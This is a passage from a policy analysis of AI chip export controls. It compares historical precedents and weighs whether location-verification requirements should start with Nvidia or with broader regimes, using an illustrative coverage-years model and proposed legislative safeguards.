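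Washington had been pressing the Dutch and Japanese governments since well before October 2022, according to The New York Times' *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing China's Access*. It also had leverage because American export rules can cover foreign-made products. Both allies may have preferred to regulate their own companies before the United States did it for them. They also had their own security concerns. Japan's trade minister said his country wanted to prevent the military use of its equipment, CNN (2023) reported.

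The allies agreed to act less than four months after the American rules appeared, too soon for anyone to know whether the rules were holding China back. They joined because they shared America's aim and were under American pressure.

Each government wrote its own rules. Japan's did not name China, but required approval for exports to any country that Japan did not formally recognise as having adequate controls. The governments' rules were similar enough to be useful, but their differences still cause friction. The MATCH Act now before Congress suggests that many legislators think the allies' rules don't go far enough.

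### The five cases compared

| Control | Was there evidence that it worked? | Did rivals follow? | What probably decided it | Whose design survived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining limiter, 2021 | No. Nvidia removed it by accident and others later defeated it | No | AMD had no duty to copy it and could sell to miners | Nobody's |
| Clipper chip, 1993 | No. A researcher found a way round it | No | Companies feared losing foreign sales | Nobody's |
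| Processor serial number, 1999 | Only if the software reading it was honest | Only Transmeta | Buyers objected and no rule required it | An industry group's later design for protected keys |
| CFC limits, 1986–1990 | Partly. DuPont committed itself before most substitutes were on sale | Yes | A treaty, stronger science and the prospect of profit | DuPont's in part, alongside others' |
| Chipmaking equipment, 2022–2023 | Not when the allies agreed to join | Yes | American pressure and shared security aims | Each government's own |

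The clearest difference is that binding rules supported the two controls that spread. But a rule on the leader alone was not enough. Binding American limits on aerosols in the 1970s gave European producers an advantage that they used for a decade. The industry accepted global limits once a treaty covered its main producers. The treaty also restricted CFC trade with countries that stayed outside it, so they had less to gain by refusing to join.

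A leading firm's interest in having its rivals regulated matters most when it can get the rules made into law. DuPont and the American equipment makers both stood to lose business if their rivals weren't bound by the same rules, and both had a government willing to negotiate on their behalf. Nvidia had a similar interest in 2021, since a matching limit at AMD would have left miners with fewer alternatives to Nvidia's special products, but it had no way to impose one. AT&T had a government contract and little reason to care whether competitors adopted Clipper. Nvidia now has less reason than DuPont did to want its rivals regulated, because it earns nothing extra from monitoring.

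Having few suppliers makes an agreement easier to reach and enforce once somebody wants one, but it can't explain the results by itself. Fewer than six large producers dominated the CFC business, and three countries supplied most advanced chipmaking equipment. Yet only two companies sold most of the world's gaming graphics cards, and two sold most PC processors.

Whether buyers can go elsewhere seems to matter more than whether they object. Chinese chipmakers objected strongly to the equipment controls, but they had no other source for the most advanced machines and no say in Dutch or Japanese policy. Refrigerator manufacturers disliked paying more for coolant, but it was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. By contrast, cryptocurrency miners could buy AMD cards, and companies that wanted encryption could get it from abroad. Today a neocloud that objects to monitoring has few equally good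 alternatives to Nvidia, which is a reason to act before rivals catch up.

### How much the comparison can show

Five chosen cases can suggest what to look for, but they can't establish a general rule. If a factor had nothing to do with whether a control spread but happened to be present in two of the five cases, it would match exactly the two successes one time in 10. With four such factors, the chance that at least one would match by luck is about 34 percent. That calculation is generous because it assumes that the factors are independent and that nobody knew the outcomes when choosing the cases.

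Another explanation fits all five cases equally well: built-in controls may be harder to spread, whatever the law says. The three controls that failed were product features that many buyers did not want, while the two that succeeded restricted what companies could make or sell and put nothing inside a customer's machine. If so, location checks would also be harder to spread, because they too are built in.

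That explanation is probably too pessimistic, since governments have made unwelcome monitoring devices compulsory in other industries. European law has for decades required most heavy lorries to carry a tachograph, which records driving time. But tachographs did not spread from one manufacturer's example, so they are better evidence for an industry-wide rule than for starting with a leading firm.

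A binding rule may spread a control across an industry, but the cause may also run the other way, because governments find it easier to pass rules that leading companies have already accepted. DuPont changed its position a year before the Montreal Protocol, so the treaty resulted partly from the company's cooperation.

AI chips differ from each of these precedents. Neoclouds have more to lose by cheating than the many consumers who bought Nvidia's mining-limited cards and faced no penalty for removing the limit. They are identifiable businesses that need to keep buying chips and may need export licences. A location check reveals much less than Clipper, which gave the government access to private conversations. Clipper could also be replaced by cheap software, but no software can replace an AI chip. Intel's critics were defending people in their homes, whereas most owners of data-centre GPUs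 are companies.

The successes differ from AI chips in less encouraging ways. DuPont could sell a more expensive product in place of the banned one, whereas Nvidia gives away Fleet Intelligence. Chipmaking machines are large, few and dependent on the manufacturer for maintenance, which makes them much harder to smuggle than servers. The equipment controls also determine whether a sale can take place, while most location checking happens after the sale.

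Money also helped to make the CFC limits global. Developing countries had argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch away from CFCs. The United States has not made China a comparable offer that might bring Huawei into chip monitoring.

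## Is starting with Nvidia better than the alternatives?

Starting with Nvidia would be quick but is probably not the best option. To curb smuggling, a rule that binds every chip designer and lets each choose its own method would cover more chips, and it could be in place in about a year if Congress passes the Chip Security Act. To limit frontier training, it would be better to start with the largest cloud companies, because they own most of the chips. An Nvidia-only phase makes most sense as a stopgap with a fixed end date.

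The options also check different things. Avellar distinguishes between verifying where a chip is, who is using it and what for. Nvidia's tool mainly helps with location. A programme for risky buyers would focus on users, and one for cloud companies could look at use. A government might therefore need more than one starting point.

| Starting point | Speed | Coverage at the start | Administrative burden | Main weakness |
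|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Months, since the software exists | Perhaps 4% to 8% of the world's AI computing power, or 30% of the chips at risk of smuggling | Low for BIS, since Nvidia runs the system | It may never reach other designers |
| Every designer, with a choice of method | About a year after a law passes | Potentially every newly exported AI chip | High, since BIS must judge several methods | Companies may choose weak checks |
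| An open technical standard | Several years | None | Low for BIS, moderate for companies | It binds nobody by itself |
| The riskiest buyers or countries | Days to months | A small share of all chips, but a large share of those at risk | High, since BIS must review many licences | Smugglers can go elsewhere |
| The largest cloud companies | Probably years for chips in the United States | Up to 71% of the world's AI computing power | Moderate, with few companies but complex records | They are unlikely to be the smugglers |

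### Every designer at once

BIS can issue a rule quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agency issued its 132-page remote-access rule without prior notice or comment, citing its powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The rule took effect three days after BIS announced it. BIS could try the same process for location checks, but the chip designers would need longer to prepare. Nvidia could add the timing check through a firmware update, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, while AMD would also have to build a service to receive and check the replies.

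Letting companies choose how to verify location would allow slower ones to comply in the meantime. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an approach in which machines in a data centre keep checking that nearby machines are still present. A smuggler would have to move the whole group together to avoid notice. The check doesn't show where the group is, so it would suit a site that an inspector had already visited. The article concludes that no single approach works best everywhere, because costs and the need for precision vary.

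BIS would have to decide whether AMD's audits, Google's written statements and Nvidia's pings were equally good evidence, and it is poorly equipped to do so. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling cases were more than double what BIS spends on export enforcement in a year. If BIS's staff had no time to reject weak methods, each company could choose the cheapest one BIS would accept.

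### CSET's testing period

The strongest alternative to starting with Nvidia is CSET's proposal for a testing period, during which each company would use its preferred method before BIS decided whether to mandate one.

The proposal's main advantage over starting with Nvidia is that every company would have a duty from the first day, so supporters would not need to win a second political fight to bring in AMD and Google. Before settling on a rule, BIS would also learn how well other designers' keys and software worked, which it can't learn from Nvidia's chips. Nvidia could take part with Fleet Intelligence, so the proposal would keep most of Nvidia's head start.

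CSET expects pings to do best, partly because they are easier than inspections to expand as companies install more chips.

But during the testing period companies could also choose inventory software, mail-in inspections or video inspections, all of which CSET found less robust. A smuggler might then buy from whichever vendor had the weakest check. BIS could reduce this risk by putting every method through the same test, which would include secretly moving real servers. It could also announce a closing date before the period began, because without one the temporary choice between methods could easily become permanent.

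The results would also have to be comparable. If Nvidia reported on 200,000 GPUs in Malaysia and AMD on 3,000 accelerators in Germany, BIS couldn't tell whether a difference in error rates came from the method or the location. BIS would have to require each company to include some sites in the same few countries.

### An open standard first

Writing an open standard first would do the most to stop Nvidia from controlling the design, but it would take the longest. The IETF set up its working group on remote attestation in 2019 and published the resulting architecture, RATS, in January 2023. A location standard would have to cover more, including how landmark servers measure delay and who may operate them. Companies that dislike tracking could also join the committee and slow it down. Even a finished standard would have no force until a regulator or a large buyer required it.

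The Chip Security Act would put off much of this work. Under Huizenga's amendment, Commerce would review stronger mechanisms a year after the first rule, and would support research into shared definitions and into practices for tracing chips as part of that review. Engineers from several companies could instead start writing a specification now and revise it as the testing period produced results.

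### The riskiest buyers or countries first

BIS has already required licences for chips sent to five countries, and it could require location checks in the same countries.

A few buyers may account for much of the risk. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, notes that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and has owners who may have ties to China. At $40,000 each, that would buy about 115,000 GPUs, roughly as many as Fleet Intelligence covers worldwide, although some of the money was presumably spent on other equipment. BIS could learn more from one audit of such a company than from a year of reports from neoclouds that volunteered.

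BIS would first have to know which buyers were risky. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that in China, shell companies can hide who really benefits from a purchase and people can redirect chips after import. Smugglers can use the same methods in Malaysia. They can also move to a country that isn't on the list, and the Commerce Secretary can add that country only after somebody notices.

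A worldwide system would leave fewer such gaps, and the United States has tried to create one. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different chip import limits. Industry and allied governments protested, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The shorter list of five countries is easier to defend politically, but BIS still has to process the licences, and CSET's *Export Controls* page points to a Bloomberg report on staff shortages and licensing bottlenecks at BIS.

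### The largest cloud companies first

The five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, so a rule for them could reach more of it than a rule for one chip designer. It would also cover TPUs and Trainium chips, not only Nvidia's GPUs.

Checking the location of these chips would achieve little, since the hyperscalers have little reason to smuggle them. A regulator would want to know who was using large groups of chips, and for how long. BIS's remote-access rule already covers part of this for customers headquartered in China. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold applies to the total across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work over a network. A customer can't stay below it by splitting a job between two connected buildings. A domestic law could apply the same counting method to all large customers.

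BIS has also previously written a location condition for data-centre operators. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes National Validated End User status, a special authorisation open only to applicants that could verify their chips had stayed in the intended country. BIS named timing-based checks as one acceptable way to verify this. But the authorisation came from the AI Diffusion Rule, so it left some useful wording but no practical experience.

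A cloud-first regime would leave out 29 percent of the world's computing power, or almost 6 million H100-equivalents, including that of SpaceXAI, which trains frontier models on its own chips. The regulator would also have to rely heavily on records kept by the companies it inspects, at least until someone developed reliable ways to check those records.

### A simple model of waiting

Whether to start with Nvidia or wait for a complete regime depends on how many chips the first phase would cover and how that phase would affect the chance of a complete regime. The illustrative model below uses assumed probabilities. It counts coverage-years, where one coverage-year means checking all the relevant computing power for one year.

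Suppose a full regime would cover 90 percent and could arrive after three years, leaving seven years of a ten-year period. If the government waits for the regime, and it has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the expected result is 7 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 3.15 coverage-years.

Now suppose that the government starts with Nvidia and covers a share *c* immediately, and that the full regime has a probability *p* of arriving after three years. The expected result is:

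coverage-years = 10*c* + 7*p*(0.9 − *c*)

The first term is ten years of Nvidia-only coverage. The second is the extra coverage in the last seven years if the full regime arrives. We assume that *p* falls to 30 percent, because some legislators would think they had already dealt with the problem.

| Choice | Coverage from the start | Chance of a full regime | Expected coverage-years |
|---|---|---|---|
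| Wait | 0% | 50% | 3.15 |
| Nvidia first, wide coverage | 30% | 30% | 4.26 |
| Nvidia first, narrow coverage | 8% | 30% | 2.52 |

With 30 percent coverage, starting with Nvidia is clearly better, and would remain so unless the chance of a full regime fell below about 4 percent. With 8 percent coverage, waiting is better, and starting with Nvidia would be worthwhile only if the chance of a full regime were above about 41 percent. The 30 percent figure is close to the earlier estimate for chips at risk of smuggling, while 8 percent is the top of the range for all AI computing. If coverage were only 4 percent, waiting would have a larger advantage. The same first phase could therefore be a good choice for export control and a poor one for governing AI more broadly.

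The first phase could also do harm by delaying the full regime. With 8 percent coverage and the chance of a full regime still at 50 percent, a delay of about 15 months would cancel the benefit of starting early. If starting with Nvidia caused no delay and didn't lower that chance, it would always be better than waiting.

The model leaves out the risk that a partial regime gives officials false assurance and leads them to drop other enforcement. In the 30 percent case, starting with Nvidia is ahead by 1.11 coverage-years, and the partial regime lasts an expected 7.9 years. If officials dropped enforcement worth 14 percentage points of coverage in each of those years, that advantage would disappear.

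The model also assumes that checking a third of the chips is worth a third as much as checking them all. That is reasonable for preventing smuggling but not for enforcing a limit on training, where one large gap could make the other checks worthless. If only years under the full regime count, waiting gives an expected 3.5 years and starting with Nvidia gives 2.1. Even checking 90 percent of chips might not be enough, because the unchecked chips would amount to about 2 million H100-equivalents.

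Another omission is a reason to start early, though not necessarily with Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power over time, so more people could break an agreement and inspectors would have to look for smaller facilities. A year of coverage now may therefore be worth more than one in the 2030s.

### Safeguards for an Nvidia-only phase

Four safeguards would make it less likely that a first phase ended badly.

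| Safeguard | Problem it addresses | Who could require it | Who would want it enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date or trigger for extension | The rule stops at Nvidia | Congress or BIS | Legislators worried about smuggling, and perhaps Nvidia |
| An expiry date | A stopgap becomes permanent | Congress or BIS | Nvidia and its customers |
| Published test results | Officials trust a check that doesn't work | Congress or BIS | Rival designers and outside researchers |
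| A specification that rivals help write | Nvidia's design becomes the standard | Commerce | AMD, Google and smaller designers |

A fixed date for extending the rule is hard to manipulate, but it might arrive before other designers are ready. A trigger could respond to events, for example by extending the rule to everyone once other designers' chips made up 20 percent of the computing power exported to the five high-risk countries. A successful trial would be a poor trigger, because Nvidia's rivals would then benefit if the trial failed. Congress could set a date two years ahead, let the trigger bring it forward, and permit one postponement if Commerce published its reasons. AMD and Google would then come under the rule unless someone decided to leave them out.

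The extension date would be harder to abandon if it were set in a law rather than a regulation. BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without enforcing it, and could drop a date it set itself just as easily.

An expiry date is risky because the checks might lapse with nothing to replace them. Suppose the Nvidia-only phase ended after three years whether or not a full regime had arrived. In the model's 30 percent case, deadline pressure would have to raise the chance of a full regime from 30 to 53 percent just to make up for the lost coverage. In the 8 percent case, it would have to raise the chance only to 36 percent. Expiry therefore makes more sense when the first phase covers little. A safer version would end the Nvidia-only terms but keep the duty to verify.

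Huizenga's amendment has no expiry date, but it would require Commerce to report to Congress on stronger mechanisms after two years and then annually for three more. Legislators could use each of those four reports to ask why requirements still differed between companies.

The reports would have to be unclassified but could include a classified annex, where Commerce might be tempted to put embarrassing error rates. BIS would be similarly tempted if it had already approved the tool. Congress could deal with this by barring BIS from giving a tool any weight in licensing decisions until the tool's test results were public. AMD and Nvidia would then each have a commercial reason to look for flaws in the other's results.

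Employees could reveal problems that a published test missed. CNAS suggests rewarding people who report export violations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, does for violations of its own rules. The commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty, and the scheme has helped it collect at least $7 billion since 2011. Senators from both parties proposed a version for export controls in April 2025. Such a reward would give an engineer who knew a neocloud was faking its location reports a strong reason to report it.

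Rival designers have mixed motives for helping to write the specification. They would prefer a neutral format to Nvidia's, but they would also benefit from delay as long as only Nvidia's customers had to comply. Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to consult them but give them no control over the outcome. Commerce could set a deadline of perhaps a year and publish its own draft if the companies had not agreed by then.

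### Who would hold Commerce to its promises?

Congress is the only body with enough power to enforce all four safeguards, since export-control law leaves companies and campaigners little room to sue. For now, it also has a motive to enforce them. In Hendrix's transcript of the December hearing, Tim Scott described the two parties as "of one mind" on national security, and Elizabeth Warren said she had not met an American who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has also called for technology restrictions in the defence bill, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

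The Senate Banking Committee has shown it is willing to pressure Commerce as well as Nvidia. It authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). A future committee could question his successor about a missed extension date in the same way.

Congress might not bother to extend the checks to other vendors. The scandal over Huang and Megaspeed explains much of the present attention, and an overdue rule for AMD's accelerators in 2029 would attract much less. Nvidia would have the most lasting reason to complain, because its customers would still face checks that its rivals' customers did not. But Nvidia could ask Congress to end the checks altogether, so legislators would do better to write the extension date into the law while they are still interested.
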